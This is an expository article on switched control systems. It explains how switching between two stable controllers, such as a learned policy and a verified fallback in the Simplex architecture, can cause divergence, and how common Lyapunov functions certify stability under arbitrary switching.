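# Instability from switching between stable controllers

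## Background: controllers, stability and switching

Control theory studies how to steer machines and processes towards a target. Two controllers may each bring a system safely to its target when used alone, yet switching back and forth between them can make the system diverge. This instability from switching matters wherever software or a person chooses among several controllers, as in aircraft, cars and mobile robots. It has become more pressing now that neural networks steer some machines, with a simpler controller as a backup.

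### State, controller and closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future motion. For a mass on a straight track, these are the position x and the velocity v. Position alone is not enough, because a mass at x = 1 could be moving toward the origin or away from it. A controller is a rule that computes an input u, such as a force, from the state. Connecting the controller to the system makes a closed loop, in which the input affects the state and the state in turn determines the input.

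A unit mass moves on a frictionless track with position x and velocity v, and a controller applies a force u to bring it to x = 0. Newton's law gives dv/dt = u. A soft controller, u = -x - 0.1v, pulls the mass back like a weak spring with a little friction, so the motion obeys dx/dt = v and dv/dt = -x - 0.1v. A stiff controller, u = -4x - 0.1v, has the same friction and a spring four times as strong.

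Engineers write such equations compactly as dx/dt = Ax, where x is the whole state written as a column and the matrix A holds the coefficients. The rows of A are (0, 1) and (-1, -0.1) for the soft loop, and (0, 1) and (-4, -0.1) for the stiff loop. The general formulas below also use x this way, but in the spring example x is the position.

### Three grades of stability

The target is an equilibrium, a state at which nothing moves. It is stable if trajectories that start near it remain near it: for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a start within δ never leads farther out than ε. It is asymptotically stable if, besides, trajectories that start nearby converge to it. It is exponentially stable if they converge at least as fast as a decaying exponential, so that

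‖x(t)‖ ≤ M e^(-βt) ‖x(0)‖

for some constants M ≥ 1 and β > 0, where ‖x‖ is the distance of the state from the target.

Without the friction term, the mass would oscillate forever at the same amplitude, so the system would be stable but not asymptotically stable. The system dx/dt = -x³ is asymptotically stable but not exponentially stable, because its solutions shrink only like 1/√t. Both spring controllers give exponential stability.

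The constant M matters because an exponentially stable loop can carry the state away from the target before bringing it back. If the mass is released from rest at x = 1 under the stiff controller, it passes close to the target after 0.79 seconds at a speed of 1.92. By then the state's distance from the target, √(x² + v²), has grown from 1 to 1.92, so M must be at least 1.92.

A short calculation shows whether a linear system is stable. For the soft loop, x = e^(λt) is a solution if λ² + 0.1λ + 1 = 0, which gives λ = -0.05 ± 0.999i. These two numbers are the eigenvalues of A, the values λ for which Aw = λw has a nonzero solution w. The imaginary part sets how fast the mass oscillates, and the real part sets how fast the oscillation grows or dies away. In the soft loop, the amplitude halves about every 14 seconds. The stiff loop has eigenvalues -0.05 ± 1.999i, so it oscillates about twice as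 fast and dies away at the same rate.

The system dx/dt = Ax is exponentially stable if and only if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. Such a matrix is called Hurwitz. For these linear systems, asymptotic and exponential stability are equivalent.

A digital controller works in steps, described by x(k+1) = Ax(k). Each step multiplies the component of the state associated with an eigenvalue by that eigenvalue, so stability requires every eigenvalue to have an absolute value below one. The largest of these absolute values is the spectral radius of A. If the soft loop is sampled once a second, the matrix that takes one sample to the next has spectral radius e^(-0.05), or 0.951, so the oscillation loses about 5% of its amplitude per step. Both tests apply to a single fixed matrix.

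### Lyapunov functions

A second way to prove stability, due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, also works for nonlinear systems and for systems whose equations change over time. The idea comes from energy. In the soft loop the energy is E = ½x² + ½v², the first term for the stretch of the imagined spring and the second for the motion. Differentiating gives

dE/dt = xv + v(-x - 0.1v) = -0.1v².

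Friction drains energy whenever the mass moves. At the turning points, where v = 0, the drain pauses for an instant.

A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and strictly decreasing along trajectories until they reach the target. If such a function exists, trajectories that start near enough to the target converge to it. If V also grows without bound as the state moves away from the target, trajectories converge from every starting state.

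For linear systems one can look for V among the quadratic functions V(x) = x'Px. Here P is a symmetric matrix and the prime turns a column into a row. With two state variables this is just an expression px² + 2qxv + rv². The product rule gives dV/dt = x'(A'P + PA)x. So one picks a matrix Q that is positive definite, meaning that x'Qx > 0 for every x other than zero, and solves the Lyapunov equation

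A'P + PA = -Q

for P. Then dV/dt = -x'Qx, which is negative away from the target. The equation is linear in the entries of P, so for the spring it amounts to three ordinary equations in three unknowns. In discrete time V changes by x'(A'PA - P)x per step, and the equation to solve is A'PA - P = -Q.

Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) note in their survey, *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, that a positive definite solution exists exactly when A is Hurwitz. It is therefore enough to consider quadratic functions for a single linear loop, but not for several loops.

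For the spring with Q equal to the identity matrix, the results are short enough to check by hand:

| | Soft controller | Stiff controller |
|---|---|---|
| Control law | u = -x - 0.1v | u = -4x - 0.1v |
| Eigenvalues | -0.05 ± 0.999i | -0.05 ± 1.999i |
| Period of oscillation | 6.29 s | 3.14 s |
| Energy | ½x² + ½v² | 2x² + ½v² |
| Lyapunov function | 10.05x² + xv + 10v² | 25.0125x² + 0.25xv + 6.25v² |
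| Its rate of change | -x² - v² | -x² - v² |

The soft loop's Lyapunov function is close to twenty times its energy. The small term xv keeps the function decreasing at the turning points.

The states with V(x) ≤ c form a sublevel set. Since V decreases along every trajectory, a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it, so the set is called invariant. For the soft loop these sets are almost circular, while for the stiff loop they are ellipses about twice as tall in v as they are wide in x. A set that is invariant under one controller may not be invariant under another. For a mass at rest at x = 0.99, the soft loop's V is 9.85. It never rises above that value under the soft controller, but under the stiff controller it climbs to about 36 in less than a second.

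The region of attraction of a controller is the set of states from which it brings the system to the target. In a stable, purely linear loop, that is every state. Real motors have limited force, which can shrink the region drastically. For example, suppose the system dx/dt = x + u, which is unstable without control, has the controller u = -2x and a motor that limits u to between -1 and 1. When |x| is at most 0.5, the motor can supply the full control input, and the state decays as dx/dt = -x. When x is between 0.5 and 1, the motor is at its limit, but x still decreases because dx/dt = x - 1 is negative. When x is above 1, dx/dt is positive and x grows without bound. The same holds for negative x by symmetry, so the region of attraction is -1 < x < 1.

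Invariant sublevel sets give inner estimates of this region. An engineer who uses V = x² and analyses only the range in which the motor is below its limit can certify the set V ≤ 0.25, which is half of the true region. An estimate that is too large is unsafe, and one that is too small excludes states from which the controller would have recovered. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for robots.

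### Switched systems

Liberzon and Morse (1999), in *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, define a switched system as a family of continuous-time subsystems and a rule for switching between them. The subsystems are called modes. Shorten and colleagues give the example of a car with a manual gearbox. Each gear is a mode with its own differential equation for the speed, and the driver switches modes by changing gear. The spring with its two controllers is a switched system with two modes.

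The switching signal, usually written σ(t), gives the active mode at each moment. Mathematicians normally require it to have finitely many switches in any bounded time interval. The state does not jump at a switch. When the system switches from the soft controller to the stiff one, the mass keeps the same position and velocity at that instant, and only its acceleration changes.

For linear modes this yields an explicit formula. Let e^(At) be the matrix that carries the state forward by a time t in the mode with matrix A. If mode 1 runs for two seconds and mode 2 for the next three, the state at the end is

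x(5) = e^(3A₂) e^(2A₁) x(0).

Longer signals add more factors on the left. Stability under switching depends on how these products grow, which the eigenvalues of A₁ and A₂ taken separately do not determine.

The course notes *Switched systems* distinguish time-driven switching, in which σ depends only on time, from state-dependent switching, in which the mode changes when the state crosses a boundary. For the spring, "change controllers every three seconds" is a time-driven rule, and "use the stiff controller whenever |x| exceeds 1" is a state-dependent rule with its boundary at |x| = 1. TU Delft's lecture slides *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* add rules that depend on both time and state, and rules with memory. Once the starting state is given, a state-dependent rule also produces an ordinary signal σ(t), but different starting states generally produce different signals.

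Analyses also differ in which switching signals they allow. Under arbitrary switching, every signal is allowed, and a guarantee must hold for all of them. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, give two reasons for assuming arbitrary switching. An engineer may not know the switching logic, and a system that is stable under every signal leaves the engineer free to design the logic for performance alone. Every mode must then be stable by itself, because the allowed signals include those that never switch. Constrained switching allows only some signals. Hespanha's review of Daniel Liberzon's book *Switching in Systems and Control* divides the constraints into limits on how often switches may occur and limits on where in the state space they may occur.

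A system with many possible switching signals needs a uniform definition of stability. Suppose the spring may switch any finite number of times. The mass converges under every such signal, because the last mode is stable and runs forever. But badly timed switches can enlarge the swing, and a signal with enough of them drives the mass arbitrarily far out before it converges, so no track is long enough for every signal. The definition of uniform exponential stability that Shorten and colleagues use rules this out by requiring one M and one β that hold for all solutions under all admissible signals.

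### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a safety design that pairs an unverified controller with one whose behavior engineers have verified by proof. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the testing of new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines and to upgrades of control software during operation. The unverified controller is now often a learned policy, which is a trained neural network. It runs by default because it performs better. The verified controller, or fallback, is simpler and may only bring the machine to a safe halt. A decision module monitors the state and sometimes the learned policy's proposed action. It switches to the fallback when continuing would be dangerous and switches back once the danger is over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich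 and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path on a sidewalk. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) drives the robot. The decision module predicts the state one control period ahead and switches to a conventional path-following controller if the predicted state is outside the region that this controller can handle safely.

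Such a machine meets the definition of a switched system. The robot under the learned policy is one mode, the robot under the fallback is the other, and the decision module's output is the switching signal. In the delivery robot, that signal depends on both the predicted state and the time since the fallback took over, so it is partly state-triggered and partly time-triggered. A proof that the fallback is stable applies only while the fallback is in control, so it does not rule out instability from alternating between the two controllers. Nesti and colleagues list this instability among the hazards of their own design.

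The designer of a decision module therefore has to determine which switching signals are safe and what they must know about each controller to be sure. If the designer knows only that both modes are stable, the module must restrict when it switches. More detailed knowledge of how the two modes relate to each other can loosen or remove those restrictions. With a learned policy, the designer may not even have a proof that the first mode is stable.

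## How two stable controllers can produce divergence

In the spring example, let the learned policy be the soft controller, u = -x - 0.1v, and the fallback be the stiff controller, u = -4x - 0.1v. Each is exponentially stable on its own. Suppose the decision module runs the soft controller while the mass moves away from the target and the stiff one while it returns. The mass then swings wider each time, and the amplitude grows without limit.

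### Half a cycle of the spring

Start the mass at x = 0 with speed 1. Under the soft controller its position is

x(t) = e^(-0.05t) sin(ωt)/ω, with ω = 0.9987.

The mass stops at x = 0.927 after 1.52 seconds, when tan(ωt) = ω/0.05. The stiff controller then takes over and pulls the mass back to x = 0 in another 0.80 seconds. The mass arrives with a speed of 1.78.

The system is linear and symmetric about the target, so the same thing happens on the other side, starting from the higher speed. Each half cycle takes 2.32 seconds and multiplies the speed by 1.78. After ten half cycles, or 23 seconds, the mass crosses the target 321 times as fast as it did at the start.

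The extra speed comes from the change of stiffness at the turning point. A spring of stiffness k stores ½kx² when stretched by x. At the turning point, x = 0.927, switching from the soft spring to the stiff one quadruples the stored energy from 0.43 to 1.72. Switching back at x = 0 doesn't change the energy, because neither spring is stretched there. Friction removes about 21% of the energy over the half cycle, so the energy grows by a net factor of 3.17, the square of 1.78. Since there is no actual spring on the track, the motor supplies the added energy. It brakes the mass gently on the way out, then pushes it back over the same distance with four times the spring force.

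The Lyapunov functions of the two loops remain correct throughout. Their values during the first swings show why they do not help:

| Moment | Time | Position | Velocity | Soft loop's V | Stiff loop's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the target | 0 s | 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 6.25 |
| First turning point | 1.52 s | 0.927 | 0 | 8.63 | 21.5 |
| Back at the target | 2.32 s | 0 | -1.78 | 31.7 | 19.8 |
| Second turning point | 3.84 s | -1.65 | 0 | 27.4 | 68.1 |

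The soft loop's function falls from 10.0 to 8.63 while the soft controller is active, as the stability proof guarantees. It then climbs to 31.7 while the stiff controller is active, a period the proof does not cover. Likewise, the stiff loop's function falls while the stiff controller is active and climbs while the soft controller is active. Each controller raises the other loop's function by more than it lowers its own.

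A decision module could follow this rule without anyone intending harm. It would only need to switch to the fallback whenever the mass comes to rest away from the target, and return control as soon as the mass is back at x = 0. The test for returning control checks the mass's position but not its speed, so it passes exactly when the mass is moving fastest.

If the rule is reversed, with the stiff controller on the way out and the soft one on the way back, each half cycle multiplies the speed by 0.44, and the mass settles much faster than under either controller alone. More friction also prevents divergence, even under the worst switching signal.

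Switching between stable modes cannot make a linear system with a single state variable diverge. If each mode has the form dx/dt = -ax, with its own positive rate a, then |x| always shrinks at least as fast as it would in the mode with the smallest rate, and the order of the modes does not affect the final value. With two variables, a stable loop can temporarily carry the state farther from the target, as the stiff loop does. Divergence requires both this temporary growth and a switching signal that interrupts each mode before the decay has made up for that growth.

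### Fast switching and the average of the modes

Very fast switching can cause divergence in a different way, which does not depend on catching an oscillation at the right moment. Take two modes with the matrices

A₁ = [[-1, 10], [0, -1]] and A₂ = [[-1, 0], [10, -1]].

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are -1, so both modes are exponentially stable. In mode 1, the second variable decays by itself and drives the first. From the state (0, 1), the first variable follows 10te^(-t), which rises to 3.7 after one second and then decays. In mode 2, the first variable drives the second. Alternating between the modes lets each variable drive the other before the decay sets in.

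To see the result for very fast switching, let each mode run for half of a short period T. For small T, e^(AT/2) is close to I + AT/2, where I is the identity matrix. One period therefore multiplies the state by

e^(A₂T/2) e^(A₁T/2) ≈ I + ½(A₁ + A₂)T,

up to terms of order T². To this accuracy the system moves as if it had a single mode whose matrix is the average of the two. That average is [[-1, 5], [5, -1]], with eigenvalues -6 and +4. A state with equal components grows like e^(4t), or about 55-fold per second. An exact calculation for a period of 0.02 seconds gives a growth rate of 3.998 per second, and even a period of 0.2 seconds gives 3.81.

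The two modes need not be active for equal shares of the time. If mode 1 is active for a fraction α of the time, the larger eigenvalue of the weighted average is -1 + 10√(α(1-α)), which is already +0.4 at α = 0.02.

Shorten, Ó Cairbre and Curran (2000) proved the general result in *On the Dynamic Instability of a Class of Switching System*: if some weighted average of the modes has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, then some periodic switching signal makes the state grow without bound. Their proof expands the product of matrix exponentials as above and shows that the neglected terms cannot cancel the growth when the period is short enough.

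Shorten and colleagues also used the theorem to show how little two modes need to differ for switching to cause instability. Switching between two diagonal matrices with negative diagonal entries is stable, because each variable decays separately in both modes. They kept the eigenvalues the same in both modes and turned the eigenvectors of one mode slightly. However small the turn, they could make switching unstable by making one of the decay rates large enough. Switching between two controllers can therefore be unstable even when their eigenvalues match and their eigenvectors nearly match.

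Shorten and colleagues explain in their 2007 survey that fast switching can bring the state arbitrarily close to any point that a mixture of the modes could reach, even if the proportions of the mixture change over time. A real controller can switch only as fast as its sampling period allows, and the same limit applies to chattering.

A quick test for a dangerous pair is to take weighted averages of the two controllers. If any average is unstable, some switching signal makes the system unstable. If every average is stable, switching may still cause divergence, as it does in the spring example. Averaging the spring's two controllers gives u = -kx - 0.1v with k between 1 and 4. This is a spring of intermediate stiffness with the same friction, and its eigenvalues have real part -0.05. Switching fast enough in any fixed proportion is therefore harmless. The divergence comes from switches synchronized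 with the oscillation.

If every average is stable, the next step might be to test all periodic signals. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (Morris, 2025) reviews when this is enough to guarantee convergence under every signal. It is enough for linear systems with two state variables, because constant mixtures and periodic signals always include a worst case. Bochi and Morris have announced the same result for three variables, and Morris shows that it fails for four.

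Morris's construction starts from a two-variable pair that is exactly on the border of instability. The worst switching signal for this pair is periodic and keeps the state circulating forever without growth or decay. Every other periodic signal makes the state decay. Morris combines two copies of the pair into a four-variable system with four modes, and runs one copy faster than the other by an irrational factor. A periodic signal could keep both copies circulating only if its period were a whole multiple of both copies' periods, which the irrational factor makes impossible. Every periodic signal therefore brings the combined state to zero. A signal that never exactly repeats can still keep both copies circulating, so that the state stays bounded but does not converge. Testing only periodic signals would miss this failure to converge.

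### The published counterexamples

The best-known published example follows the same pattern as the spring. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, took the matrices

A = [[-0.1, 1], [-10, -0.1]] and B = [[-0.1, 10], [-1, -0.1]].

A and B both have eigenvalues -0.1 ± 3.16i. Their trajectories turn clockwise along slowly shrinking ellipses, which are tall for A and wide for B. Branicky's rule uses A in the second and fourth quadrants and B in the first and third. In the second quadrant, the state moves from the short axis of a tall ellipse to its long axis. In the first quadrant, B then moves it from the short axis of a wide ellipse to its long axis. Each quarter turn takes half a second and, without decay, would multiply the distance from the origin by √10. Decay reduces this factor to 3.01, so one full turn of about two seconds multiplies the distance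 by 82.

Branicky plotted ten seconds of this motion, starting with both coordinates at one millionth. In that time, the distance from the origin grows more than a billionfold. TU Delft's slides use the same pair, sped up tenfold.

Stability depends on the switching rule. When Branicky exchanged the roles of A and B, the system became asymptotically stable, as the spring does when its rule is reversed. He also considered using A on one side of a line through the origin and B on the other, which is stable for any such line. On the line, a quadratic Lyapunov function is a constant times the squared distance from the origin. Each mode is active from one crossing of the line to the next, half a turn later. Its Lyapunov function decreases during that time, so the state is closer to the origin at the second crossing. The spring is also stable with the soft controller when x is positive and the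 stiff one when x is negative.

By 1999 this instability was part of a wider research programme. Liberzon and Morse organised their survey that year around three problems: when a system is stable under arbitrary switching, when it is stable under useful restricted classes of switching signals, and how to construct switching signals that stabilise it.

In both the spring and Branicky's example, the state's velocity jumps at the switch. At the spring's first turning point, the acceleration jumps from -0.93 to -3.71. Carmona, Freire and colleagues (2005) showed in *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* that a switched system can diverge even when the handover is smooth.

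Consider a system with three state variables that has one mode when one of the variables, x, is positive and another when x is negative. The matrices of the two modes differ only in the column that multiplies x. That column has no effect on the boundary x = 0, so both modes produce the same motion there. Such a system can still diverge when both modes are stable, although this can't happen with only two state variables.

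In the analysed case, each mode has one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. A trajectory spirals toward the origin while it approaches the mode's focal plane, the plane in which the oscillation takes place. The two modes' focal planes can be tilted very differently, so when the state crosses the boundary between modes, it may be close to the old mode's plane but far from the new mode's. Its distance from the origin can then grow for a while, and after one pass through both modes the state may be farther out than it started.

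The argument about a line through the origin does not apply because the boundary is now a plane. The state can enter and leave a mode in different directions from the origin, so it can be farther from the origin when it leaves, even though the mode's Lyapunov function has decreased.

Carmona and colleagues found that the long-run motion takes place on a cone-shaped surface, which attracts nearby trajectories. They proved that the state can spiral inward, circle forever or spiral outward on this surface. In the outward case, only states on two half-lines starting at the origin still converge to it.

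They also described a two-variable pair that is stable when each mode governs one half of the plane, but unstable when the plane is divided into eight sectors and the modes alternate from one sector to the next. As with Branicky's pair, whether the system diverges depends on the switching boundaries as well as on the controllers.

### What the counterexamples establish

Each of these examples proves that a destabilising signal exists, which refutes the claim that a system is safe under arbitrary switching whenever all its modes are stable. The examples do not show how common such signals are. When the spring's controller switches at equal intervals, regardless of the state, stability can depend irregularly on the length of the interval. Switching every second multiplies the swing by 1.64 every two seconds, for almost any starting state. Switching every two seconds also makes the swing diverge,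 by a factor of 1.36 every four seconds. The swing dies out when the controller switches every half second, every 1.5 seconds or every three seconds. For any pair of stable linear modes, sufficiently slow switching is safe.

A decision module's switches depend on the state, so they can automatically synchronise with an oscillation, as the spring rule's switches do at every turning point. The same dependence can make a system safe, as in Branicky's example with a single line. Because the signal is not drawn at random, even a precise count of the harmful signals would be of little help in predicting whether a given system diverges. That requires analysing the rule together with both controllers.

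Branicky's thesis, which made the counterexample known, also shows that switching between two conventional controllers can be stable. It analyzes an aircraft whose control logic switches between a controller that tracks commands and another that holds the angle of attack at a fixed limit. Engineers had previously tested the stability of such systems only in extensive simulations. Branicky proved that the state converges from every starting point for a realistic set of cases.

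Because stability depends on the switching signal, careful switching can also make a system exponentially stable even though its modes are unstable, as Lin and Antsaklis point out. For example, the matrices [[1, 0], [0, -3]] and [[-3, 0], [0, 1]] each make one variable grow, but their average has both eigenvalues at -1, and alternating between them for equal times makes both variables shrink over each full cycle.

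Running the spring's divergence backwards in time gives a second example. Reversing time changes the sign of the friction, so the controllers become u = -x + 0.1v and u = -4x + 0.1v, and either one alone makes the oscillation grow. It also swaps the outward and return motions, so the stiff controller now acts as the mass moves away from the target and the soft one acts as it returns. Switching this way divides the speed by 1.78 every half cycle, so the two unstable controllers together bring the mass to rest at the target.

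## Common Lyapunov functions: safety under any switching

The spring could not have diverged if a single Lyapunov function had decreased under both controllers. A common Lyapunov function is one that decreases in every mode. If one exists, the switched system is uniformly stable under arbitrary switching.

### The theorem and its proof

The proof is short for linear modes and a quadratic function V(x) = x'Px. Suppose that P is positive definite and that Aᵢ'P + PAᵢ is negative definite for every mode i. Then V falls in every mode. Since there are finitely many modes, some number β > 0 satisfies

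dV/dt ≤ -2βV

at every state, whichever mode is active. Since V does not jump at a switch, V(x(t)) ≤ e^(-2βt) V(x(0)) for every switching signal. Let p and q be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. Then V lies between p‖x‖² and q‖x‖², which gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(q/p) e^(-βt) ‖x(0)‖.

Neither √(q/p) nor β depends on the switching signal, as uniform exponential stability requires. For nonlinear modes, V always falls at least as fast as its slowest rate of decrease among the modes at the current state. With finitely many modes, this slowest rate is positive everywhere except at the target, so V still falls to zero under every signal.

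The spring has a common Lyapunov function if its controllers supply more friction. Let them be u = -x - dv and u = -4x - dv, where d was 0.1 until now. For d = 2, try

V = 4.5x² + 2xv + v².

V is positive away from the target because 4.5 × 1 exceeds 1². Its rate of change is -2x² + 3xv - 2v² under the soft controller and -8x² - 3xv - 2v² under the stiff one. An expression -ax² + bxv - cv² with positive a and c is negative for every nonzero state if b² < 4ac. Here b² is 9 for both controllers, while 4ac is 16 for the soft one and 64 for the stiff one, so V falls under both.

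The eigenvalues of P are 0.73 and 4.77, and V falls by at least 12% per second in either mode. However the switches are timed, the state never gets more than 2.55 times as far from the target as it was at the start, so a track of finite length is enough for every switching signal. The guaranteed decay rate is pessimistic, because the bound on the distance shrinks like e^(-0.065t), while the soft controller alone moves the mass toward the target roughly like e^(-t).

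A common Lyapunov function also decreases under any weighted average of the modes, because its rate of change is then the same weighted average of its rates in the individual modes, which are all negative. This rules out the instability from very fast switching. Lin and Antsaklis state that a system with linear modes is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when it is stable with a matrix that varies over time in any way among the weighted averages of the mode matrices. The spring with d = 2 therefore remains stable if its stiffness drifts between 1 and 4 instead of jumping. The function V guarantees stability for the wider range from 0.76 to 8.24.

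### The converse theorems

If we can't find a common Lyapunov function, the system may be unsafe or the method may be too weak. Converse theorems show that the method is strong enough in principle, because every switched system that is uniformly exponentially stable under arbitrary switching has a common Lyapunov function.

Molchanov and Pyatnitskiy proved this for linear modes in 1989. As Shorten and colleagues recount, the function can always have the form V = x'L(x)x, where the matrix L(x) is constant along each line through the origin but can vary between lines. The function is strictly convex, and its value quadruples when the state doubles, as with a quadratic function. One can also choose a piecewise quadratic function, a piecewise linear function, or a sum of even powers of linear expressions.

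*On the existence of a Lyapunov function for a family* (Martin and Dayawansa, 1996) showed the equivalence for linear modes and gave an example in which no quadratic function works. *A Converse Lyapunov Theorem for a Class of Dynamical Systems* (Dayawansa and Martin, 1999) treated completely random switching between a fixed set of possibly nonlinear vector fields.

*On universal classes of Lyapunov functions for linear switched systems* (Mason, Chitour and Sigalotti, 2022) gives the construction behind such theorems. It defines V(x) as the largest value, over all switching signals, of the integral of ‖x(t)‖ over all future time when the state starts at x. This value is finite if the system is uniformly exponentially stable. Suppose the system runs for a short time under any signal, then follows the trajectory with the largest integral from its new state. That whole path was possible from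 the old state, so V must have fallen by at least the integral over the initial stretch.

Computing this V requires knowing the worst signal from every state, which is the original problem. In practice, engineers search within a manageable class of functions.

### Searching for a quadratic function

The most common choice is the class of quadratic functions. The unknown is the symmetric matrix P, and the conditions are

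P positive definite, and Aᵢ'P + PAᵢ negative definite for every mode i.

Engineers call these conditions linear matrix inequalities because they are linear in the entries of P. Every weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the solutions form a convex set. Convex optimization software can search such a set quickly and without getting stuck at a poor local answer.

The same software can also prove that no solution exists. It looks for symmetric matrices Xᵢ, one per mode and not all zero, such that x'Xᵢx is never negative and

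Σ (AᵢXᵢ + XᵢAᵢ') = 0.

If some P met the conditions, multiplying this sum by P and adding up the diagonal entries would give a negative number, which contradicts the zero on the right.

For the two spring controllers with friction d, the matrices

X₁ = [[1, d], [d, 1]] and X₂ = [[0.5, -d], [-d, 2]]

make the sum vanish, as a reader can check by multiplying out. Both qualify as long as d is at most 1, so no common quadratic function exists for d ≤ 1. For every d above 1, one does exist. An example is V = (2 + d²/2)x² + dxv + v², whose rates of change are -dx² + 2xv - dv² under the soft controller and -4dx² - 4xv - dv² under the stiff one. Both are negative exactly when d > 1.

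According to Shorten and colleagues, the numerical search becomes ineffective when the number of modes is very large, and the solver's yes-or-no answer gives little insight into why a common function does or does not exist.

### An exact test for two planar modes

For two stable modes with two state variables each, an eigenvalue test can replace the search for a common quadratic Lyapunov function. Such a function exists if and only if neither A₁A₂ nor A₁A₂⁻¹ has a negative real eigenvalue.

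One direction follows from simple algebra. If V = x'Px decreases under A₂, it also decreases under A₂⁻¹, as multiplying A₂'P + PA₂ by A₂⁻¹ on the right and by its transpose on the left shows. A common quadratic function for A₁ and A₂ therefore also decreases under A₁ + γA₂ and A₁ + γA₂⁻¹ for every γ > 0, so neither matrix can send a nonzero state to zero. A negative eigenvalue of A₁A₂ would contradict this, because if A₁A₂w = -γw for some nonzero w, then A₁ + γA₂⁻¹ sends A₂w to zero. Likewise, a negative eigenvalue of A₁A₂⁻¹ would make some A₁ + γA₂ send a nonzero state to zero. Shorten, Mason and colleagues (2004), in *A unifying framework for the SISO circle criterion*, prove the other direction by examining pairs that only just fail to have a common quadratic function.

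For the spring,

A₁A₂ = [[-4, -d], [4d, d² - 1]],

whose diagonal entries add up to d² - 5 and whose determinant is 4. Its eigenvalues solve λ² - (d² - 5)λ + 4 = 0. They are real and negative when d ≤ 1, and complex or positive when d > 1. The eigenvalues of A₁A₂⁻¹ are 1 and 1/4 for every d, so only the first product matters. The test confirms the threshold of d = 1.

The same calculation for two stiffnesses k₁ and k₂ gives the condition d > |√k₂ - √k₁|. The square root of each stiffness is that loop's natural frequency, at which the mass would oscillate without friction, so the friction must exceed the difference between the two natural frequencies.

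Part of the test extends to systems with any number of state variables. When two linear controllers act through the same motor, their closed-loop matrices differ only by the product of a column vector and a row vector. Such a pair has a common quadratic Lyapunov function exactly when A₁A₂ has no negative real eigenvalue. For three or more planar modes there is no equally simple test, but if every three modes share a quadratic Lyapunov function, then all of them do.

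### Safe switching that no quadratic function can prove

The test for A₁A₂ involves A₂⁻¹, a mode the real system never enters. A pair can fail the test because switching between A₁ and A₂⁻¹ would be dangerous, even though switching between A₁ and A₂ is safe. This happens with the spring over a range of friction values.

Finding that range requires finding the worst switching signal. For two planar modes of this kind, *A note on stability conditions for planar switched systems* (Balde, Boscain and Mason, 2008) reduces the problem to checking a single "worst trajectory", which always follows the mode that drives the state farther outward. It switches modes only at states where the two modes point along the same line. If the worst trajectory reaches the origin, every other trajectory does too.

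For the spring, the two modes move the state in the directions (v, -x - dv) and (v, -4x - dv). These are parallel only when x = 0 or v = 0. The worst switching signal is therefore the one that made the spring diverge earlier. It uses the soft controller on the way out and the stiff one on the way back.

If the outward motion takes t₁ seconds and the return t₂ seconds, each half cycle multiplies the speed by

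R = 2e^(-d(t₁ + t₂)/2).

The factor 2 is the ratio of the natural frequencies, and the exponential is the loss to friction. For d below 2, the times are t₁ = arccos(d/2)/√(1 - d²/4) and t₂ = (π - arccos(d/4))/√(4 - d²/4), with angles in radians. At d = 0.632 they are 1.32 and 0.88 seconds, and friction halves the speed, so R = 1. The general formula of Balde and colleagues gives the same expression.

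| Friction d | Eigenvalues of A₁A₂ | Common quadratic function | Worst factor R per half cycle | Arbitrary switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -1.00, -3.99 | none | 1.78 | can diverge |
| 0.4 | -1.06, -3.78 | none | 1.28 | can diverge |
| 0.632 | -1.16, -3.44 | none | 1.00 | bounded, may never settle |
| 0.8 | -1.31, -3.05 | none | 0.84 | safe |
| 1 | -2, -2 | none | 0.68 | safe |
| 2 | -0.5 ± 1.94i | exists | 0.22 | safe |

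When friction is between 0.632 and 1, any switching is safe, but no quadratic Lyapunov function can be used to prove it. An engineer who relies on quadratic functions would therefore ask for 58% more friction than is needed for safety.

By the converse theorems, a common Lyapunov function exists in this range, and we can construct one from the worst trajectory. On that trajectory, at d = 0.632, a mass that leaves the target at speed 1 turns at x = 0.66 and returns at speed 1, so the state traces a closed curve. We can take this curve as a level curve of V and define V elsewhere by scaling, so that doubling the state quadruples V. When the friction d is above 0.632, both controllers push the state inward across the curve wherever the mass is moving. V stops decreasing for an instant at the turning points, but the mass does not stay there, so V decreases along every trajectory. *Common Polynomial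 Lyapunov Functions for Linear Switched Systems* (Mason, Boscain and Chitour, 2004) uses this kind of construction to give a family of functions, described by only five parameters, that covers all safe pairs of planar modes.

Lin and Antsaklis quote another example from the literature on robust stability, a pair that amounts to a spring with friction 1 and stiffness 0.06 or 1.94. No common quadratic Lyapunov function exists, because the natural frequencies differ by 1.15. The formula for R, adapted to these stiffnesses, gives 0.58, so arbitrary switching is still safe by a wide margin. A Lyapunov function built from quadratic pieces proves that it is safe.

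Polynomials of higher degree narrow the gap. In a 2022 paper, Mason and colleagues tested two modes that spiral inward at the same rate, one along circles and the other along ellipses α times as wide as they are tall. Arbitrary switching between them is safe for α from 1 up to about 1.367. Quadratic functions are enough to prove this only up to 1.22, while polynomials of degree 4 are enough up to 1.325, degree 16 up to 1.36 and degree 32 up to 1.3647.

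The 2004 paper by Mason, Boscain and Chitour proves that every safe linear system has a common polynomial Lyapunov function, but that no fixed degree is enough for all such systems, even those with two planar modes. The spring shows why. As the friction falls towards 0.632, the level curves of any polynomial that works must approach the closed curve of the worst trajectory, which is made of pieces of two different spirals. If a bounded degree were enough, some polynomial would be constant along this curve. Since it would be constant along part of a spiral, it would be constant along the rest of that spiral down to the origin, where it is zero. The polynomial would then be zero everywhere.

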